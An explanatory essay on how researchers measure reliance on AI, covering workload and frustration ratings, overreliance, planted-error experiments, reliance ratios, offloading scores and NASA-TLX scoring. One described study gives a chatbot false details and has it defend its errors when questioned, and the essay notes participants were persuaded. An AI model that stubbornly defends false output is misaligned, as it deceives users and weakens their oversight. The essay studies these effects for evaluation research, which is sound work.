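# What Workload, Frustration and Confusion Reveal About Reliance on AI

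## Why easy work with AI can mean help or complacency

Researchers who study how people work with AI systems often ask participants how hard and frustrating the work felt, and some check chat logs for signs of confusion. This practice comes from human factors research, which studies people operating machines such as aircraft and industrial plants. Evaluators now consider the answers alongside test scores when they judge whether an AI system makes its users more capable. But work can feel easy because the system helped or because the user stopped checking the AI's output.

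Suppose two analysts, Ines and Paul, each have to summarize a forty-page inspection report in one page that includes twelve figures. Both have a language model write the draft. Ines spends half an hour checking all twelve figures against the report. Paul assumes they are right and spends half an hour on the wording. The draft contains no errors, so both hand in correct summaries, and both rate their effort at 30 out of 100. Colleagues who did the job without AI rate theirs at 70. Ines and Paul match on time, accuracy and rated effort, but if the draft had contained a wrong figure, Ines would probably have found it and Paul would not have.

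### Uplift, reliance and trust

*Uplift* is how much more people achieve with an AI system than comparable people achieve without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, shows that organisations use the word differently. RAND, a US research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and Anthropic's usage has a similar focus. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which does not involve human performance.

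People most often confuse uplift with the effect of having AI, which can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term "a misnomer" because some "uplift studies" find no gain. Uplift is also easy to mistake for learning, but Ines may be no better at summarising reports on her own than she was last week.

*Reliance* is acting on an AI system's output. It is a behaviour, but people confuse it with *trust*, which is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the standard account. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review borrows a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.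 Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

What people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research showing that some people report high trust but then choose manual control, while others report low trust but still rely on poor automation, particularly when they are overloaded. Lee and See mention an odder result, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes caught more automation failures than low scorers (53.4% against 18.7%).

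### How reliance goes wrong

Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's basic terms in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they attribute much of it to false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effects on the people left to run it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

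The words *overreliance* and *underreliance* are clearer here than "misuse", which in AI safety usually means using a model to do deliberate harm. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected or corrected. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite knowing enough to spot it. Heavy use isn't necessarily overreliance, since someone can consult a model two hundred times a day and never accept a wrong answer. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped, and it can look like healthy caution. Ines was cautious, but she did not underrely, because she used the figures once she had checked them.

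*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Paul may be complacent, but he has not overrelied yet, because overreliance means accepting a wrong output and the draft contained no errors. Complacency can go on for months without consequences.

Paul's effort rating is not enough to tell whether he is complacent. Suppose a fraction *p* of drafts contain an error, a check finds it with probability *q*, a missed error does harm *L*, and a check takes effort *c*, with harm and effort measured on the same scale. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. If one draft in fifty has an error, a check always finds it, and *L* is a hundred times *c*, then the expected harm avoided is twice the effort of checking, and Paul should check. If only one draft in a thousand has an error, the expected harm avoided is a tenth of the effort,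 and he was right to spend his half hour on the wording.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct instead of searching and judging for oneself. It is close to complacency, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. Drnec and colleagues trace automation bias to the mere presence of an automated system, possibly because people prefer the least mental effort, whereas complacency involves poor monitoring. Paul may be complacent if he never opens the inspection report, but he shows automation bias if he remembers a different figure from the report and uses the model's figure anyway.

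Lee and See recommend matching trust to what the machine can do. They plot the person's trust against the machine's capability. On the diagonal, the two match and trust is *calibrated*. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They also want trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it changes when capability does. A user who trusts a model about equally whether it is right 60% or 99% of the time has poor resolution. Finally, they want *specificity*, which means attaching trust to particular functions and moments. Ines might trust the model's prose but not its arithmetic, or trust it less on days when the report consists of bad scans.

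Calibrated trust makes appropriate reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, since trust, as Lee and See put it, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use a stricter, purely behavioural standard, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong in each case and act on the difference. Testing whether people can do this requires some of the advice to be wrong, so experimenters plant errors.

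### One effort rating, several explanations

*Workload* is the mental and physical effort a person experiences in doing a task. It is easily confused with difficulty, which is a property of the task. The same inspection report may exhaust a newcomer but take a veteran little effort. Researchers mostly measure workload by asking people about it, often with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales. *Affect* covers feelings such as frustration, confusion, confidence and relief. People probably lump affect and workload together because frustration is one of the NASA-TLX scales, but a person can work very hard happily, or be furious at a form that takes a minute to fill in.

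The two ratings of 30 can be split into points for writing and checking, though real ratings are rough overall judgements and don't add up this neatly. In this example, the colleagues' 70 consists of 50 points for writing and 20 for checking. Ines's 30 is 10 for writing and 20 for checking, while Paul's 30 is all writing. The AI saved Ines 40 points of writing that she no longer needed to do. It saved Paul only 20 points of writing, and he saved the other 20 by dropping the checks, so his total also fell by 40. More participants won't separate the two cases, because a bigger sample only gives a more precise average of the same total.

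High workload can also lead to reliance on AI. Overloaded people rely on automation even when they don't trust it, so someone may hand a task to the AI because they are swamped and then report that it took little effort.

People who skip the checks can still feel sure of themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, some with an optional chatbot whose accuracy the experimenters controlled through hidden prompts. Shaw gave the figures for the first experiment in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People without the chatbot got about 46% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when it gave correct answers and 31% when it gave wrong ones. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the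 time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Their confidence went up even when the advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave distinguish *cognitive offloading*, such as giving a sum to a calculator, from *cognitive surrender*, where the user accepts the machine's judgement with hardly any scrutiny. Both should make the work feel easier. The 80% figure does not predict everyday use, because the experimenters made the chatbot wrong on purpose and the participants had little reason to expect it.

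*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has evidence that people who do worse with AI could have tried harder. When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Paying for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more. The study concludes that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". Shaw and Nave also tried payment and feedback, but these did not get rid of the effect. Bored volunteers may check far less than people who badly want the right answer, so their low effort ratings would give an evaluator a poor guide to how motivated users behave.

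### Frustration is no easier to read

High frustration may mean that the tool is bad, or that the user is checking carefully, since it is tedious to look for a mistake in fluent text that is mostly right. If Ines had rated her frustration at 60 and Paul had rated his at 10, Ines would still have been the safer worker.

Frustration can also come from ambition. A novice who tries a difficult technical job without AI may see within an hour that it is hopeless and go home fairly calm. Another novice, who can ask a model for help, may get past the first obstacle and then spend two days stuck on the fourth. The second novice will report more frustration but has got much further. Comparing average frustration between novices with and without AI would make the AI look harmful, even though the two groups were frustrated by different parts of the job.

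People can complain about AI and still make progress. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some of those with AI complained that its answers were so detailed that sifting through them slowed their work. More people still finished in the AI group than in the group without it, but with only five people in each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

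### Gaining on average while accepting every error

A chatbot can improve people's accuracy even when they rely on it too much, so evidence of uplift is not evidence against overreliance, or the reverse. Shaw's figures illustrate this. Let *r* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, and assume that people behave the same way whatever *r* is. Average accuracy with the chatbot is 0.71*r* + 0.31(1 − *r*), against 0.46 without it, so chatbot users are more accurate on average when *r* is above 0.375. At *r* = 0.9 they average 67%, a gain of 21 points, but when they open the chat they still follow wrong advice about four times in five.

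A person who accepts every output scores exactly *r*, the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who would have scored 46% alone gains 44 points with a catch rate of zero (the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a user detects and corrects). Raees and Papangelis also note that always going along with a very accurate system can raise performance, but they count this as compliance, not appropriate reliance. The average also treats all errors alike, and a 44-point gain would hardly make up for accepting a wrong drug dose.

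Conversely, a user who catches every error gains no speed if finding the errors takes all the time the AI saved.

### Process, outcome and the two worries of safety evaluators

An outcome measure records how the work turned out, such as whether the summary was correct or how many questions the person got right. A *process measure* records how the person did the work, such as whether Paul opened the inspection report. Workload and frustration ratings are indirect process measures.

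Either kind can mislead alone. Outcomes made Ines and Paul look identical. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has the reverse problem. Its trial had five people reproduce the computations in 20 research papers, with and without AI agents, and found that the agents helped them finish faster and recover better when they got stuck. There was no answer key, so the trial could not show whether the reproductions were correct. (The five were also coauthors of the study, which can't have helped.)

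Researchers disagree about whether outcomes or process should define good reliance. For tasks with no single right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues favour outcomes. They count relying on the model as appropriate if the person reaches the goal and as overreliance if the person misses it. This is practical, but it would count Paul's reliance as appropriate even though he was lucky. Shaw and Nave want more attention to the process, meaning whether people hand work over to the AI, check its output or overrule it. The Los Alamos team would record both. It also warns observers to document how participants interact with the AI and to avoid inferring what they think or feel, which applies directly to frustration and confusion.

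Safety evaluators need both kinds because they worry about two different users. One is the novice with bad intentions, who might use a model to do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them, seven looked at worst-case misuse by an attacker. The other user is the overseer, who must catch the AI's mistakes before they cause damage.

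Blind acceptance is the hazard in an overseer, but it limits what a novice can achieve as long as the model makes mistakes, because a person who can't recognise a bad instruction will follow it and fail. A better model removes that limit without the novice learning anything, so a failed attempt today is weak evidence of what a novice could do next year. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often fail to separate how well users do with AI now from how well they would do a few years after a model's launch.

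Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people will still have to oversee AI for legal and social reasons even as models improve, and that mistakes get harder to detect as outputs become more convincing. When an overseer reports an easy shift, the AI may have made no mistakes, or the overseer may have missed some.

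## Testing whether reliance was right

An evaluator can tell Ines and Paul apart by putting a wrong figure into the draft and seeing who finds it. The evaluator needs to read their effort ratings alongside a record of which AI outputs were wrong and what each user did with them.

Asking people how much they relied on the AI is a poor substitute for measuring how often they followed its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance did follow the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did.

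### Accepting and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which makes four cases. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, name them as follows:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | correct adherence | wrong overriding |
| AI is wrong | wrong adherence | correct overriding |

Wrong overriding is underreliance. Wrong adherence is overreliance if the person could have known better.

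When a decision has only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. If each case is a share of all decisions, then:

- AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding
- Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding
- Catch rate = correct overriding ÷ (correct overriding + wrong adherence)

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven decisions out of ten. A person who always follows it gets seven right, and a person who always overrides it gets three. Suppose someone follows it seven times. If those are the seven right recommendations, the person scores ten. If they include all three wrong ones, the person scores four. Someone who picks the seven at random averages 5.8, which is worse than always following the AI, even though they follow it exactly as often as it is right.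 The example shows that the quantity of reliance is separate from its quality.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares people's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task. People fall short partly because they follow the AI too often or too rarely, and partly because they fail to tell good recommendations from bad. These problems probably need different remedies, since a stern warning might make people follow the AI less but won't help them pick out the wrong answers.

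Most tasks done with a language model have more than two possible answers. Ines might spot a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong figure, so the evaluator has to score her replacement.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

A person who accepts right advice may have known the answer already. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. Four outcomes remain:

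| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

Two ratios summarise them. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

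- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Say a person's initial answers match the AI's on 70 of 100 questions. Of the other 30, the AI is right on 20 and the person is right on ten. The person switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 20, so RAIR is 0.9, but keeps their own answer on only four of the ten, so RSR is 0.4. Always switching would give a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and never switching would give the reverse, so only someone who can tell right advice from wrong scores high on both.

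Simpler measures hide mistaken reliance on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the example it is 24 out of 30, or 0.8, which counts the six mistaken switches the same as the correct ones.

Reporting only one of the two ratios can be just as misleading. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways for an AI to explain its advice. Explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but lower RSR than no explanation, so an evaluator who looked only at RAIR would have recommended them. The estimates are imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1% to 25%), but the pattern suggests that examples made people more willing to follow advice in general.

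Researchers disagree about whether accepting wrong AI advice is overreliance when the person had already made the same mistake alone. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted it as overreliance, which they call the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves the case out, and two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations. The traditional count is better for estimating how many errors get past the person and the AI together, while the narrower count is better for estimating how many the AI caused.

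Asking people for a first answer without AI help also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on that answer, and that many real decisions don't include such a step. Nearly all the experiments in the review still used it.

The method makes little sense for Ines, since she can't write down twelve figures before she has opened the inspection report. She could have caught a wrong figure only if she had the report and enough time. In work like hers, the practical test is to plant errors and count how many people catch. The errors have to be detectable, because missing an undetectable one isn't a sign of carelessness. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is to follow the AI whenever it is more accurate on average.

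### Comparing people with and without the AI, and the AI without people

To measure uplift as well as catch rates, an evaluator needs a comparable group working without AI, preferably chosen at random. The evaluator should also score the AI working alone, because people may gain a lot from an AI without improving its answers, or while making them worse.

Most of these comparisons come from the trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the bonus questions, each team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

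| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Humans, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Humans, after seeing the AI answers | 81.7% |

The humans gained 39 points. Copying one AI at random would have gained them about 17, so comparing their result with the AI-alone score shows what they contributed themselves. They also beat a hypothetical player who always knew which AI to copy. The team reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AIs were right at first. Schemmer and colleagues would call that collaboration and leave it out of the reliance ratios.

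The teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the AIs. They missed 3.9% of the chances to take a correct AI answer, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues describe the second figure as a share of the times when the humans were initially correct. If that includes questions on which the AIs were also correct, then the teams gave in more than 1.7% of the time when they were right and the advice was wrong. Although the players were keen to win and had watched the AIs fail in earlier rounds, agreement still misled them. When one AI repeated their wrong answer, they failed to take the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

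None of these scores shows what people can do without the AI afterwards. Testing that requires giving both groups a comparable task without AI, days or weeks later. Comparing the AI users only with their own earlier scores would not be enough, because the unaided group also learns from practice. If the AI users do better than the unaided group on the later task, they learned something from using the AI. If they do worse, they may have lost skill or missed the practice that builds it. Raees and Papangelis note that experiments on reliance rarely measure such deskilling.

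The uplift still counts if people do poorly on the later test, since they may always have the AI available. A poor result matters more for an overseer, who needs the skill to recognise the AI's mistakes.

### A reliable AI hides careless users

Here is an invented example of why the evaluator needs to know the AI's error rate. People succeed at a task 75% of the time without AI. With AI, they succeed 95% of the time when its output is right, because they occasionally spoil or reject a good answer. When its output is wrong, they succeed only if they catch the error. With an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*:

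Success = (1 − *e*) × 0.95 + *e* × *c*

Careful users catch 70% of errors and careless users catch 10%. The last column assumes that the AI alone succeeds whenever its output is right.

| AI's error rate | Careful users (*c* = 0.7) | Careless users (*c* = 0.1) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.695 | 0.70 |

When the AI errs 5% of the time, both groups score far above the 0.75 that people score without AI, and they differ by only three points. When it errs 30% of the time, careful users still gain 12.5 points, but careless users do worse than people without AI. Careless users stop benefiting when the error rate reaches about 24%, while careful users would still benefit until it reached 80%.

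At the lower error rate, even the careful users do slightly worse than the AI alone (shown in the AI-alone column), because the good answers they spoil outnumber the errors they catch. To improve on the AI alone, they would need to catch more than 95% of errors at the lower error rate, but only 12% at the higher one.

A trial with a reliable AI would also have to be very large to detect the carelessness from success rates. With one task per person, the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power) gives about 1,240 people per group at the lower error rate and about 80 at the higher one. Planting errors raises the error rate, so a trial of practical size can detect the difference.

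Real catch rates can fall between the two in the invented example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a catch rate of 0.4, the gain in the example would disappear at an error rate of about 0.36.

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but people adjust how carefully they check. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to rely too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a weaker one. Someone who has just found three planted errors will probably look harder for a fourth, so a trial with many of them may overstate how often people catch mistakes in ordinary use. An evaluator could plant errors at two or three different rates and see whether the catch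 rate changes.

### What people do when a chatbot misleads them

Planted errors show that users missed something, but not how they missed it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people used the mouse and keyboard. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked on their own computers with a task page on one side of the screen and a GPT-4 chatbot on the other. A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds.

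Everyone did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. They ranked one set with the chatbot and the other without it. The chatbot gave a doctored version of the experts' ranking.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as that a sneeze flushes out cells, where the article had particulates.
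- **Trip.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen and could check facts online. The chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices and places that were not in the city.

The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors if anyone questioned them. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the person's work. For the quiz, they measured how much further people's rankings were from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it. Access to the chatbot made people's rankings worse in both survival scenarios.

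The researchers next looked for habits that went with high or low scores. After discarding incomplete logs, they had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second, and turned each action into 37 numbers describing its type, time, page and details such as the length of pasted text. They then trained a neural network called an autoencoder to compress each window into 64 numbers and rebuild the original from them, so that similar stretches of behaviour got similar numbers.

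A clustering algorithm grouped the similar windows. It found 154 clusters, and the researchers kept 54 whose overreliance scores held up on data set aside for testing. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers read the most typical windows in each cluster and described five patterns:

| Pattern | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
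|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards |
| Reading the task first (summary, trip) | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task page near the start, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot (quiz) | Looked back at its answer for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
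| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and moved large blocks of text | Moved to particular words and changed them |
| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not appear |

People who showed the hesitation pattern seem to have noticed that something was off. One message in their cluster read, "But there is no air on the moon?" A participant who argued with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me." Doubt did not protect them, so an evaluator who treated confusion or hesitation as a sign of checking would have marked some of the most misled users as careful.

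The quiz's design may have produced much of this pattern, though. Liu and colleagues interpret it as people sensing a problem but failing to verify it elsewhere. However, participants were supposed to do the quiz without outside information, so the obvious way to check a doubt was to ask the chatbot, which had been instructed to defend its mistake. The researchers reply that real models often stick to wrong answers too. Some do, but if a model corrected its error when challenged, the same hesitation would lead people to catch the mistake. The cluster also contains only nine people.

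Time pressure could also explain the behaviour that looks careless. The researchers made the task hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish within 15 minutes, and told them to use it. A student who pasted a paragraph unread may have been complacent, or may have made a sensible choice with four minutes left and little at stake.

The scoring has weaknesses too. For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers divided the number of surviving errors by the number they had planted, so a person could score as careful just by writing a very short summary. The score also can't detect underreliance, because someone who ignored the chatbot completely would get a perfect result, whether out of good judgement or stubbornness.

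The link between behaviour and overreliance is weaker than it looks in the table. Each window is labelled with the person's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful checking by someone who later gave up counts as overreliant behaviour. Windows that start a second apart are nearly identical, so thousands of windows may represent a few dozen people. The researchers interpreted each pattern afterwards, using theories of fast and slow thinking and the two sentences each participant wrote about their strategy. These interpretations could be wrong, because a long pause might come from doubt or from a distraction such as a text message.

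The patterns also don't reliably sort people into types. Liu and colleagues quote one participant both as someone who kept most of the chatbot's ranking in the quiz and as a low-overreliance user who corrected its summary of the article. They say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. For now, the patterns are better for helping an evaluator choose which sessions to inspect than for replacing planted errors.

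### Measuring how much work people hand over

Planted errors are hard to use in long projects, where people ask an AI for many different things and there may be no single right answer. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much of the work a person hands to the AI. Software records the person's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as writing a function or testing a button. The model then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result without it.

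If the person took *n* steps and the imagined version without AI has *m* steps, the offloading score is (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*. Say a programmer takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and each of those two would have taken six steps by hand. The version without AI has 8 + 12 = 20 steps, so the score is (20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5, which means the AI saved half the steps.

To test the score, the researchers hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. It was, averaging 0.451 against 0.308 (*p* = 0.018). The share of AI-written code in the final product was also higher in that group, but the difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.072). Workload ratings on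 the NASA-TLX hardly differed, at 3.63 and 3.56.

The recordings suggest how developers with one hour relied more on the AI. They reused its output directly in 25.6% of their labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for developers with four hours, and rejected its output less often.

The score depends heavily on the imagined version without AI. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the replacement steps plausible, but a rating of three out of five was enough to count as plausible. The score weights every step equally, however much time or effort it took. The study tested the score against only one influence on reliance, time pressure, and only in programming.

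Even a perfect count of the work handed over would not show whether handing it over was wise, because the offloading formula doesn't account for whether the AI's output was correct or whether anyone verified it. If Ines's checking and Paul's polishing came to the same number of steps, they would have the same offloading score.

Padmakumar and colleagues accept that the score needs to be paired with a measure of outcome, and they chose understanding. After finishing, each developer answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Developers who offloaded more tended to understand less, but the correlation was very weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had offloaded a fair amount and still understood their programs well. Removing people who don't fit a trend makes the trend look stronger, so the second figure is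 not good evidence that offloading harms understanding.

Five of the 11 developers in that group said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model to avoid getting stuck in one way of thinking. The highest offloading score among them was 0.65. A cut-off based on the other developers would have flagged some of these people as overreliant when they may have been learning. However, the developers answered the questions straight after the task, about a program they had just built. It would take a later test to find out whether they could build the next one without AI.

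The score is even harder to interpret for novices. It is based on the assumption that an average person would have reached the same result in more steps, but some novices could not have finished at all without the AI. For them, the AI made the task possible rather than shorter, and only a comparison with unaided novices can measure that effect.

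## Rating workload with NASA-TLX

Planted errors and logs can show whether people caught the AI's mistakes, but not how demanding they found the work. Researchers can measure that with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a task. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, originally for aviation. It is now also used in driving, surgery, power plants and software.

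Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By that definition, Ines and Paul's equal effort ratings are for different levels of performance, because her effort produced a checked summary and his didn't. Hart and Staveland knew about this problem, and note that people facing heavy demands can reduce the workload they feel by dropping parts of the task or lowering their standards.

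### The six scales

NASA's manual describes a three-year programme with more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. An earlier version had nine scales, which the developers found too many to use in a cockpit or simulator. Some were also poor measures of workload: fatigue turned out to be irrelevant to it, and stress overlapped with frustration. The final version has six:

| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
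|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling and other physical activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
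| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low to high |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt | Low to high |

People mark each answer on a line divided into 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The three demand scales are about the task, and the other three are about the person's response to it.

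The full wording of the frustration question also lists the opposite feelings as secure, gratified, content, relaxed and "complacent". A complacent user who answers honestly should therefore score low on frustration. The word presumably has its everyday sense of self-satisfied here, but the overlap with complacency about AI makes it harder to treat low frustration as a good sign.

### Weighted and raw scores

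The original procedure has a second part because people mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or annoyance. Each person sees the names of the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from zero to five. To get the overall score, the evaluator multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15.

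Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which they call the *raw* TLX.

Suppose Mara, a colleague of Ines and Paul, summarises one inspection report without AI and a similar one with it. She rates both and does the paired comparisons once:

| Scale | Weight | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
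| Temporal demand | 3 | 55 | 35 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Effort | 4 | 65 | 35 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 55 |
| **Raw score** | | **45** | **32.5** |
| **Weighted score** | | **58.3** | **36** |

The weighted scores come from these sums:

- Without AI: (5 × 70 + 0 × 10 + 3 × 55 + 2 × 30 + 4 × 65 + 1 × 40) ÷ 15 = 875 ÷ 15 = 58.3
- With AI: (5 × 40 + 0 × 10 + 3 × 35 + 2 × 20 + 4 × 35 + 1 × 55) ÷ 15 = 540 ÷ 15 = 36

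Both of Mara's totals fall with the AI, although her frustration rating rises by 15 points. That rise adds only 2.5 points to her raw score and one point to her weighted score, so the drops in mental demand and effort outweigh it. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the AI had made the job easier and would have no reason to ask what had frustrated her. Evaluators should report all six scales separately, even if they also report a total.

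The size of the drop also depends heavily on the weights. Mara's weighted score drops by 22 points. If she had ranked frustration first, then physical demand, performance, temporal demand, mental demand and effort, the same ratings would have given a drop of less than two points.

Under NASA's manual, one set of weights can cover several versions of a task only if the sources of workload are similar, and a distinctly different task needs new weights. Writing a summary and checking one written by AI may well count as different tasks. But if Mara gave new weights for the AI version, her two totals would differ partly because the weights had changed.

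There is little evidence that the weights are worth this trouble. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared raw and weighted scores. The raw version was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, "so it seems you can take your pick." Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, object that anyone who answers the pairs consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale therefore always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one gets none, even if the person thought the two were almost equally important.

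The raw version is probably better for comparing people with and without AI, because the separate scales matter more than the total. But testing all six scales raises the chance of a false positive. If the scales were independent and the AI had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one scale showed a "significant" difference. The scales overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still sensible to name the one or two that matter before collecting data.

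### The performance scale runs backwards

On five of the six scales, a high number means more of the thing named, but on the performance scale it means the person did badly. Hart and Staveland set it up this way because better performance usually goes with lower workload, so all six numbers should rise together when a task gets harder.

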